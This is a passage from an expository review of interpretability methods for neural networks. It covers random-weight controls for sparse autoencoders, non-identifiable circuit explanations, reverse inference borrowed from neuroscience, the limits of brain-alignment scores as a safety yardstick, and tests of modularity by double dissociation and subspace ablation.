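Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model described each feature and then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, the descriptions predicted activity about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, particularly in the larger models. The descriptions did no better than chance when the researchers gave each token a new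 random code every time it appeared, so the method needs some regularity in the input.

The features themselves were different. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, they still responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is very easy to describe, which helps to explain the high scores. So the autoencoders found something that training had produced, but the usual score didn't measure it.

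### Planting the features in advance

Researchers can use a random network to show that a method finds things that aren't there, but they need a system with known contents to test whether it finds what is there. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four types of autoencoder on the sums, giving each one exactly 3,200 features and setting its target for active features to the correct number. Nobody knows either number for a real model.

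When all 3,200 planted features were equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK type recovered only 3, but still accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the activations. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of the activations and the rarest in about three in a million. All four types then accounted for 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is worrying for safety work, where the features of interest, such as one for deception, may be rare.

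Overlap between features makes this test hard. In 100 dimensions, the overlaps between 20 active features add a typical error of about 0.45 to each feature's reading, when its true strength is around 1. With 80 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the real model that the researchers studied next, the error would be about 0.19, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real models. But TopK's near-perfect result on the equally common features shows that the activations contained enough information to find them, and the other types of autoencoder reconstructed the activations fairly well without finding them. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

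On Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some of the learned parts were fixed at random values or kept close to them. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. In one version, however, each feature's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. It could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas a random direction in this space would typically have about 0.02. The similar scores still cast doubt on the tests, but they don't show that autoencoders learn nothing.

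### When several explanations fit

A method that never finds anything in a random network can still have trouble with a trained one, because more than one explanation may fit the evidence. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available evidence could in principle determine it uniquely. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, the numbers are not identifiable, and measuring the total more precisely would not help.

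*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. The researchers trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, and found many that did so perfectly. For a single circuit, they also found several consistent accounts of what its units compute.

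They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "first only" and "second only". To test whether the network follows a given algorithm, a researcher copies an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The researchers tested two algorithms, and each passed perfectly in more than one part of the network.

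*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an example small enough to check by hand. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Three circuits could explain this behaviour: A alone, B alone, or both together. Setting every unit outside a circuit to zero shows what that circuit predicts.

| Test | Actual output | A alone | B alone | A and B |
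|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits perform perfectly on ordinary inputs. A preference for the smallest circuit doesn't help, since A alone and B alone are equally small. Only the tests that force a unit to a value rule out both. Someone who accepted the circuit with A alone, and removed A to stop the behaviour, would find that the behaviour continued. GPT-2's backup heads cause the same kind of problem.

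The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure error. An explanation's error is its average error over the questions. If each row of the table is one equally weighted question, A alone has an error of 1/4 and the circuit with both units has an error of 0. Researchers would also report how much the answer varies with the data and the random seed, and whether it beats suitable random controls. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them.

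Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the uncertainty from small samples, but it can't break a tie between candidates. A million more runs on ordinary inputs would not change the first two rows of the table. Breaking the tie requires a new kind of question, and in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The proposal therefore reveals the problem but doesn't solve it. It is also not meant for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

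Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists explain the same animal through its organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and none of these is the only correct explanation. This is a good reason not to insist on one level of description, but it doesn't remove the difficulty that Méloux and colleagues found, because their competing explanations were at the same level and served the same purpose. "A alone" and "B alone" make different predictions, and in the example both are wrong.

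### Reading a function from activity

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (February 2006), Poldrack criticised a common way of interpreting brain scans. A researcher sees activity in a brain area during a task, recalls that earlier studies found activity there when people used language, and concludes that the task involves language. Poldrack calls this *reverse inference*. The inference would be valid if the area were active only during language, but most areas respond to many things.

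He estimated how strong such an inference is for part of Broca's area, a region long associated with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language, or 19%, and in 199 of the other 2,353, or 8%. Activity there was about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. Seeing that activity should raise someone's estimate of the probability that a task involves language from 50% to 69%, or from 10% to only 20%.

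The mistake still reached newspapers in 2011, when the *New York Times* published an article that inferred people's love for their iPhones from activity in the insula. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists pointed out in a letter to the paper that such activity could reflect several mental processes, and that studies of decision-making more often link it to negative emotions.

Most methods for labelling a unit in a neural network invite the same error. A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate the unit most, sees that they are all about dogs, and labels it a dog unit. Another researcher later finds the unit active and concludes that the model is processing something about dogs. Suppose that 1% of texts mention dogs and that the unit is active in 90% of these and in 5% of all other texts. When the unit is active, the probability that the text mentions a dog is

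0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495) = 0.15

The label would be wrong about 85% of the time. The strongest examples can't show this, because they leave out the many texts that weakly activate the unit for other reasons.

This part of the problem is easier to fix in a model than in a brain. Poldrack had to estimate selectivity from other people's published studies, while a researcher with a language model can count how often a unit is active over millions of texts. Labels can also improve if they take into account similar inputs that don't activate the unit. If a unit in a vision model responds to dogs on leads but not to loose dogs, the top images alone suggest the label "dog", while comparing them with images of loose dogs shows that the lead matters. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) found that labels based on both kinds of image were more specific.

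A more accurate label still describes only what the unit responds to. Finding out what the unit contributes takes an intervention, as with Anthropic's two features for green.

### Connecting a part to a task

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that changing a part and observing the result is not enough either. They object that many studies show a part has a causal effect on some behaviour and call this a mechanism, without saying what the part does. They ask for explanations that connect all three of Marr's levels (the task, the steps and the parts).

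The levels are also supposed to guide one another. For example, neuroscientists had long known which brain areas are involved in processing speech, but they understood each area's role better only after working out what steps the task requires. Vilas and colleagues think that work on how GPT models recall facts lacked a similar analysis. Researchers had located facts in the middle feed-forward layers, but this turned out to be a poor guide to where to edit the model to change a fact. With a step-by-step account of how the model retrieves a fact, they might have better predicted where to edit.

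They doubt that researchers can avoid theory by cataloguing a network's smallest parts and working upwards. Large projects to map the brain's connections began with a similar hope and delivered less than promised. Such projects also depend on theory, since someone has to decide which parts to record and which behaviours to study. The chip study supports this view, because even a complete wiring diagram and a complete recording did not lead researchers to the adder.

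But starting from a theory does not guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues began with two different algorithms and found both in the XOR network. Someone who had tried only one would have had an explanation that linked the task, the steps and the units, and no reason to doubt it. Researchers who follow Vilas and colleagues' advice therefore also need rival explanations and an experiment that can distinguish between them.

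## Similarity to the brain as a yardstick

Some researchers compare models with brains without first explaining how either works. They record people's brain activity during reading or listening, give the same text to a language model, and fit a formula, called an *encoding model*, that predicts the recordings from the language model's activations. The accuracy of these predictions is called a *brain score*. If a high score meant that a language model works as the brain does, evaluators could learn a good deal from it about how the model will behave.

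### From activations to a score

The researcher first divides the sentences into a training set and a test set. For each voxel, the researcher then looks for weights w that turn the model's activations x into a prediction of the measured response y. The weights minimise this sum over the training set:

Σ(y − w·x)² + λ|w|²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a model with thousands of units could fit the noise in a few hundred recordings perfectly and then fail on new ones.

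Suppose the model has two units and λ is 4:

| Sentence | Set | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Training | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Training | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Training | −1 | −1 | −5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | Test | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | Test | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | Test | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 8 | Test | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

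The best weights are 1.5 for the first unit and 1 for the second. On the four test sentences, the predictions correlate with the measurements at about 0.50.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers therefore divide a model's raw score by a *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best score the noise allows. If two recordings of the same sentences correlate at 0.64, a perfect prediction of the underlying response would correlate with either recording at √0.64, or 0.8. A model whose predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.50 then has a brain score of 0.50/0.8, or 0.625. Some studies instead report the square of this number, the share of explainable variance that the model explains, which here would be 39%. Scores from different papers therefore may not be comparable.

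A high score means that some weighted combination of the model's units correlates with the brain's response. The score doesn't measure units left out of that combination or show how either system produced its activity.

### Why anyone would want a brain-like model

Mineault and colleagues consider humans an attractive model for AI safety. People cope with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean, and can cooperate, and these abilities depend on the brain's structure and the way it learns. One can turn this into an argument for using brain scores:

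1. A model with a higher brain score shares more of the brain's computation.
2. A model that shares more of the brain's computation will handle new situations more as people do.
3. Handling new situations as people do is safer, so developers can use the score to evaluate models or to design safer ones.

Most of the research bears on the first step.

### Sentence length, word rate and loudness

That step once looked strong because an influential comparison of 43 language models found that GPT2-XL accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. The same model predicted only a fifth of line breaks correctly, so its perfect score is better evidence about the dataset than about the model. Networks with random weights also scored well, which led some researchers to conclude that the transformer architecture is itself brain-like.

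*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) reanalysed the same three datasets and found simpler explanations for the earlier results. The signal in a brain scanner changes slowly, so scans taken a few seconds apart look alike. Earlier studies had shuffled the scans before splitting them into training and test sets, which put near-copies of the training data in the test set. With this split, a predictor that used only closeness in time did better than the language models. When the researchers kept neighbouring scans together, random networks predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage already predicted. Those two properties, together with a fixed list of numbers for each word, also accounted for most of what the trained models predicted.

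Studies that use speech also have to account for word rate, the number of words a listener hears per second. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) cites an analysis in which word rate and fixed word vectors explained most of the variance in brain activity that transformers could explain.

Researchers can control for such confounds by measuring how much variance the model explains beyond them. Suppose a model explains 21% of the variance in a voxel, sentence length alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 22%. The model then adds only 2 percentage points to what sentence length explains. A paper that reported only the 21% would give a very different impression.

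Several studies suggest that scores can depend on a small or unexpected part of what a model represents. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) found that a few tens of dimensions predict brain activity about as well as the whole embedding, and that these dimensions also carry information about the volume of the sound. In dialogue, *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) found a strong correlation between a model's score and the number of dimensions its representations occupy. Activations that occupy more dimensions give the linear map more to fit with, which could raise the score even if the model is no more similar to the brain. *Back to the Feature* proposes examining which dimensions produce the match, because a single score does not show them.

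The most critical findings come from *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), an audit that put results through a series of tests for shared structure. No model passed all the tests, and the controls explained all 146 results. The audit concludes that prediction is insufficient evidence of shared structure, which is a weaker claim than saying that models and brains share none.

### Same words, different meanings

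Fixed word vectors do so well partly because ordinary text rarely separates the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. Fodor and colleagues wrote 108 sentences, in six sets of 18, to separate the two. One was "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Swapping the roles gives "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which describes a different event with the same words. Other variants replaced a word or added a detail such as a time or place. Thirty people read the sentences in a brain scanner, most of them seeing each sentence four times, and answered occasional questions to show that they were paying attention.

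The researchers compared the distances between sentences, using representational similarity analysis (RSA), rather than computing a brain score. They tested four kinds of model. The first averages the vectors of a sentence's words, ignoring their order. The second is the transformer, for which they averaged the results of five networks. The third represents a sentence as a graph of the relations between its words. The fourth, a hybrid, sorts the words by role, such as who acts and what is acted on, and compares two sentences role by role.

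Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with activity in the brain's language areas, and the transformers beat the word average by only 0.001. Most of these pairs come from different sets and share few words, so knowing the words is enough to tell them apart. The 918 pairs within a set are the harder test. For these, the researchers also compared the models with similarity ratings from 502 other people:

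| Model | Correlation with language areas | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

A negative value means that sentences the model scores as more similar tended to produce less similar brain activity. The transformers overestimated the similarity of swapped sentences, though they did much better than the word average. The researchers had preregistered their prediction of this order, except for the graph model.

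This is good evidence that the brain's response depends on who did what to whom, and that the transformers' sentence vectors reflect this less. It doesn't show that transformers lack this information. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, a higher correlation than that of any model in the table. The hybrid also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers represent roles, but argue that they don't combine them with word meanings as the brain does.

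The method may also have worked against the transformers, since RSA can miss a property that accounts for little of a network's variance. An encoding model could give that property more weight. People's ratings of the same sentence pairs also had almost no correlation with the brain activity. The researchers point out that the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. But if the scans don't reflect people's judgements of meaning, a model's failure to match the scans is weaker evidence that it fails to capture what sentences mean. The sentences were also few and similar in form, so the result may not hold for ordinary text.

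### A shared format or a shared mechanism

The debate over what brain scores mean intensified in 2026. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that language models and brains have arrived at a similar way of representing language. Both represent sound, grammar and meaning together, as patterns across a large population of units, and both learn these patterns from language in context. On this view, neither needs the explicit rules and categories of formal linguistics.

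Their evidence includes about 100 hours of brain activity, recorded during conversation with electrodes in people's brains. Researchers compared it with three sets of activations from Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. Activations from an early stage, close to the sound, best predicted activity in areas involved in hearing and in moving the mouth, while activations for words in context best predicted activity in higher language areas. All three sets predicted brain activity far better than labels for phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) or parts of speech did. In another study, activations from GPT-2 helped researchers track the content of a conversation in two people's brains. The content appeared in the speaker's brain just before each word was spoken and in the listener's just after.

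Nastase and colleagues claim only that the model and the brain share a format for representing language. They write that an encoding model does not by itself show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. In a September 2026 reply, Murphy also argues that alignment does not identify a mechanism, so the two sides disagree only about how much follows from a shared format.

Murphy's objection has some force here. Whisper's activations predict brain activity better than the phoneme labels do, but one can also partly recover the phonemes from those activations. If the brain did use phonemes, the activations would therefore still predict its activity fairly well, helped by the great deal of other information they contain. Whisper's advantage shows that phonemes don't fully account for the brain's activity, but it doesn't rule out that the brain uses them.

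Something similar happened with the idea that brains, like language models, constantly predict the next word. Researchers found that they could predict brain activity from a word's embedding well before the listener heard the word, and took this as direct evidence of prediction. The eLife commentary *Language Models* describes a reanalysis by Inés Schönmann and colleagues (2026), who could explain the result without assuming that the brain predicts. Because words in a sentence depend on one another, a brain that had only registered "peanut butter and" would already carry information about "jelly". Nastase and colleagues reply that the effect survives after researchers remove very predictable word pairs and the influence of earlier words, but they agree that its nature is still in dispute.

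Other recent reviews take a middle position. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) treats alignment as stronger evidence than a bare correlation, but not as proof of a common mechanism. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) identifies a deeper obstacle, which is that nobody knows the stages of language processing in the brain well enough to say what a true match would look like. Vision researchers are better placed because they know more about the stages a model would have to reproduce.

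### The best evidence for the measure

A more demanding test is whether a model and a brain carry out their processing steps in the same order. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025) recorded people's brain activity from moment to moment during 10 hours of an audiobook and compared it with 17 language models. Early layers best matched early responses to a word, and deeper layers best matched later ones. The match in order depended on the model's size and how much context it received. Sentence length or word rate alone would not obviously produce this pattern. But any system that starts with individual words and gradually adds context might, so the result is stronger evidence for a similar sequence of stages than for a similar method at each stage.

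The basic correlation is also more robust than the worst confounds would suggest. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found it again after reducing the number of dimensions and with new similarity measures. A review of 25 brain imaging studies by López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, favours the idea that models and brains converge on some of the same abstract structure.

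Parra's title says that the match is specific to human language, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Brain Score Tracks Shared Properties of Languages*, Qu (2026) compared models trained on many natural languages with models trained on other structured sequences, which in some cases scored almost as high. Qu concludes that the score picks up structure that languages share but may be too insensitive to support a claim of human-like processing. That seems about right. The measure detects something real, but much of what it detects is less specific than the first step of the argument requires.

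### From the language areas to safe behaviour

The second step would be doubtful even if the first held, because most of these scores cover only the brain's language areas, which do little of its reasoning. A model could match those areas closely and still reason in a way no person would. Safety depends mostly on *functional* competence, the ability to use language to get things done. But *From Language to Cognition* (2025), which followed models of eight sizes through training, found that alignment with the brain tracks functional competence less than it tracks *formal* competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns.

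Human-like behaviour isn't always safe. Mineault and colleagues note that people wage war, show systematic biases and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries. They recommend copying particular useful properties of the brain, such as the robustness of perception, and avoiding its known faults. A single score for overall similarity can't show whether a system shares the brain's useful properties or its faults.

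The score is also of limited use as a guide to design because it often fails to separate good models from bad ones. Mineault and colleagues report in a 2024 review that scores for vision models had been flat for about six years, though the models had improved greatly. The scores barely distinguished networks trained for different objectives, and small changes in the measure changed the rankings, so a developer would learn little from them about which objective makes a network more brain-like.

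Language models show a similar plateau within a single training run. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the brain alignment of the models in *From Language to Cognition* peaked after 2 to 8 billion of 300 billion training tokens, then levelled off or declined. The alignment score therefore didn't help in judging what the models learned in the last 97% of training. Nastase and colleagues point out that larger models tend to align better than smaller ones, but that doesn't mean further training makes a given model more like the brain.

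Scores also depend on which language the scanned people speak. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared seven models with brain scans of 112 speakers of English, Chinese or French and found that alignment followed the main language of a model's training data. An English-trained model may therefore score lower than a Chinese-trained one on Chinese speakers' scans because it was trained on less Chinese.

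Developers could use brain data to train models instead of scoring them. Researchers trained BERT to predict brain activity as early as 2019. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a newer method, which steers a model along directions that its activations share with brain scans of people doing tasks. The method raised reasoning accuracy by up to 13 percentage points across ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Brain data may therefore be useful to engineers even if brain scores are a poor yardstick. But Mineault and colleagues prefer methods that make systems safer without making them much more capable, and higher reasoning accuracy doesn't by itself show that a system is safer.

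## What it means for a network to have modules

Neuroscientists divide the brain into parts and work out what each part does. If a language model could be divided in the same way, researchers could study it one part at a time, and might be able to remove a dangerous ability without damaging its other abilities. However, "module" has several meanings, and a network can have modules in one sense but not in others.

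### Connections, functions and encapsulation

A network has *structural modularity* if its units form groups with dense connections inside each group and few between groups. A common measure, Q, is the share of connections that lie within groups minus the share expected from random wiring. Suppose six units form two triangles joined by a single connection. Six of the seven connections lie within a triangle, a share of 0.86. The share expected from random wiring is 0.5, so Q is 0.36.

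*Functional modularity* concerns what the parts do. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) measures it by computing Q from the correlations between units' activities, much as neuroscientists do with brain recordings. But two units can be correlated just because they receive the same input. In a stricter sense, a system is functionally modular if damage can remove one function while leaving another intact.

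In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) describes a looser kind of separation. He calls a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts affect one another weakly but not negligibly. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose the two cubicles in one room are at 30 and 10 degrees, and the two in another room are at 20 and 0. After a few hours, the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 10. After a few days, the whole building is at 15. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run only its average temperature affects the other room, so one thermometer per room is enough.

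The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word "module" more narrowly in his 1983 book on the modularity of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module, which include speed, automatic operation, innate development and a fixed place in the brain. A module has most of them to some degree. The most important is *informational encapsulation*, which means that the module can use only its input and its own store of information. In a well-known illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. On Fodor's account, this is because the visual system can't use what the person knows.

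Interpretability researchers need functions they can disrupt separately, in parts that affect one another only weakly. It doesn't matter whether those functions are innate or fast. Strict encapsulation would help, but a transformer's design doesn't provide it, because every layer reads from the same residual stream. Structural modularity can suggest where to look for separate functions, but the wiring alone doesn't show what a group of units does.

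Near-decomposability makes a system much easier to understand. A system of 100 units has 4,950 pairs that might interact. If the units form ten groups of ten, and a researcher can treat each group as a single thing from the outside, there are 45 pairs within each group and 45 pairs of groups, for a total of 495. Simon gives the more extreme example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Finding the combination blindly would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, it would take an average of about 500, because one can solve each dial separately.

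Simon also considered the possibility that complex systems seem nearly decomposable because people fail to notice or understand those that aren't. Interpretability research runs the same risk, since the circuits researchers have explained so far may be the ones that were easiest to separate from the rest of the network.

### The logic of double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long studied patients with brain damage to find separate functions. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with reading problems. KT could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of words with irregular spellings. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones.

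KT alone would prove little, because irregular words may simply be harder and suffer first from any damage. But if that were the explanation, WB would also have had more trouble with irregular words than with made-up ones, and WB had the opposite pattern. Together, the two patients form a *double dissociation*, meaning that each has lost an ability that the other has largely kept. Many psychologists concluded that people read by two routes, one that looks up whole words and one that applies spelling rules.

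Some apparent double dissociations come from different amounts of damage to a single system. Suppose two tasks depend on one resource. A patient with 70% of it left scores 90% on task 1 and 60% on task 2. A patient with 30% left scores 20% and 40%. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does better on task 2 than on task 1, but the first outscores the second on both. The evidence for separate functions is stronger if each patient outscores the other on one task, as KT and WB do.

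Even that pattern does not establish that there is a separate module for each task. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, trained a network to read 40 words aloud, half of them concrete, such as "coat", and half abstract, such as "cost". The network went from letters to meaning by a direct pathway, and a loop of "clean-up" units then corrected errors in the meaning. From the meaning, it produced the pronunciation. No part was reserved for either kind of word. The researchers removed random connections, repeating each kind of damage 50 times:

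| Damage | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections at the start of the direct pathway | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of connections into the clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Damage to the direct pathway mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. The difference arose because concrete words had an average of 18.2 features of meaning and abstract words only 4.7. The clean-up units helped more with words that had many features, and could repair errors in them caused by damage to the direct pathway. Abstract words depended more on the direct pathway, so the network still got many of them right when the clean-up units were damaged.

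Bullinaria thinks the disagreement over this result is about the word "module", and he half-seriously suggests that researchers stop using the word. The two pathways do contribute differently, and the result still matters for interpreting ablations. The double dissociation came from a real division within the network, but the division was between working out a meaning and correcting it, so a researcher who labelled the pathways "abstract" and "concrete" would have misunderstood both.

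Double dissociations can also arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, attribute the apparent dissociations in a single-mechanism network to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose researchers damage 1,000 copies of a network at random, and the difference between each copy's scores on two tasks averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 copies will score at least 20 points higher on the first task than on the second, and about 23 will show the reverse. Someone who published one copy from each group would appear to have found two modules.

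In very small networks, a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module. Bullinaria found that the double dissociations this causes disappeared as he added units, leaving only a tendency for regular items to survive damage better than irregular ones. He could still produce a strong double dissociation in a larger network without modules, but only by carefully balancing how regular the items were against how often they appeared in training, and choosing particular kinds and amounts of damage.

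To address these objections, researchers should average results over many lesions, compare them with the results of random damage of the same size, vary the severity, and match the tasks for difficulty and frequency in training. They also need to test what each part contributes. In Plaut and Shallice's network, for instance, one could give some abstract words 18 features. If their explanation is right, these words should respond to damage much as concrete words do. Chater argues that no general rule leads from a double dissociation to the structure of the mind, so researchers have to weigh each dissociation together with other experimental and computational evidence.

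### Two functions in two units

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network has no modules because no set of units is specialised. Suppose a network needs the number a for one function and b for another, and stores them in two units as

u₁ = (a + b)/√2, u₂ = (a − b)/√2

Later parts of the network recover a as (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and b as (u₁ − u₂)/√2. If a is 3 and b is 1, u₁ is about 2.83 and u₂ is about 1.41. Setting u₁ to zero changes the recovered values to 1 for a and −1 for b. Setting u₂ to zero changes both to 2. Because each ablation disrupts both functions, a researcher who ablated single units would conclude that the network can't be divided.

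Turning the axes clockwise by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (u₁ − u₂)/√2, which is b, and (u₁ + u₂)/√2, which is a. Setting the coordinate for a to zero and turning the axes back leaves the units at about 0.71 and −0.71. The network then reads a as 0 and b as 1, so it has lost one function and kept the other intact. The functions were already separate before the turn, but each was spread over both units.

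A rotation cannot always separate two variables, because it keeps the axes at right angles. Suppose the network stores a along the direction (1, 0) and b along (0.8, 0.6), which are about 37 degrees apart. The two units then hold u₁ = a + 0.8b and u₂ = 0.6b. No rotation gives one coordinate that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. Slanted axes can still separate them, since b = u₂/0.6 and a = u₁ − (4/3)u₂.

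Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn these cases into three levels of modularity. They take the list h(x) of a network's D activations for an input x and apply a matrix Q:

z = Qh(x) = [z_A, z_B, z_res], with d_A + d_B + d_res = D

Here z_A is meant to hold what function A needs, z_B what function B needs, and z_res everything else. The d's are the numbers of coordinates in each block. The levels differ in what Q may do:

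- **Unit-level modularity:** Q may only reorder the units, so each function must have its own units.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** Q may rotate the axes, which keeps all lengths and angles the same.
- **Linear modularity:** Q may be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space.

Each level includes the one before it. A network with mixed selectivity or superposition can therefore still be modular at the second or third level, though neither property guarantees it.

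### Recurrent networks with and without specialised units

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many tasks of the kind psychologists give animals. To see whether the units specialised, they compared how much each unit's activity varied during two tasks, A and B:

(Var_A − Var_B)/(Var_A + Var_B)

A unit that varies only in task A scores 1, one that varies only in task B scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. Some of Yang and colleagues' networks contained clusters of specialised units, but those whose units used the tanh function did not. Yang and colleagues suggested that methods based on the whole population of units might suit the tanh networks better. Driscoll and colleagues, who later found dynamical motifs in similar networks, suspected that the tanh networks were organised in a way that didn't correspond to single units.

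Saha and colleagues tested this idea with networks of 256 units trained on 11 of these tasks. They concentrated on two that have little in common, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with softplus units, whose output is never negative, 74% of the units specialised in one of the two tasks. In tanh networks, where outputs range from −1 to 1, only 30% did. A softplus unit can output almost nothing during a task that doesn't need it, which may encourage specialisation.

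To find the subspaces, the researchers adjusted Q until a simple readout from z_A could produce the answers for one task and a readout from z_B could produce those for the other. They then ran the network on new trials, setting one of the subspaces to zero at every time step. Their double dissociation index is

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

where S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own subspace is missing, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops when the other task's subspace is missing.

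Another of their experiments shows how the index works. Ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. Their accuracy was about 87% on both. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by 36.4 percentage points and on colour by 3.6. Removing the colour subspace lowered accuracy on colour by 31.4 points and on motion by 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Because guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, even perfect separation would score only about 0.37.

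For the two unrelated tasks, the results were:

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even the best division of the units that a search found reached only 0.08. Rotation revealed a clear separation, and a linear map improved on it. In the softplus networks, the linear map did slightly worse than the rotation. Since every rotation is also a linear map, the search for a linear map must have missed the best one or found one that worked less well on new trials.

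This is good causal evidence that a network without specialised units can have separable functions, but it comes from one pair of tasks chosen because they have little in common. Saha and colleagues also tried two pairs that share their main computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay. For these pairs, the index never rose above about 0.05, even with the best settings, as one would expect if the tasks use the same mechanism. The networks are therefore modular for some pairs of tasks and not for others.

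The separation was also incomplete in the experiment on motion and colour. Removing the leftover subspace, z_res, lowered accuracy on both by about 15 points, so both functions rely partly on that subspace. In Simon's terms, these networks are at best nearly decomposable.

### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also applied their method to much larger vision and language models. For these models they relied on retrieval, picking an item and checking which other items lay closest to it in each subspace. The paper's abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation, but the researchers did not run these larger models with a subspace removed.

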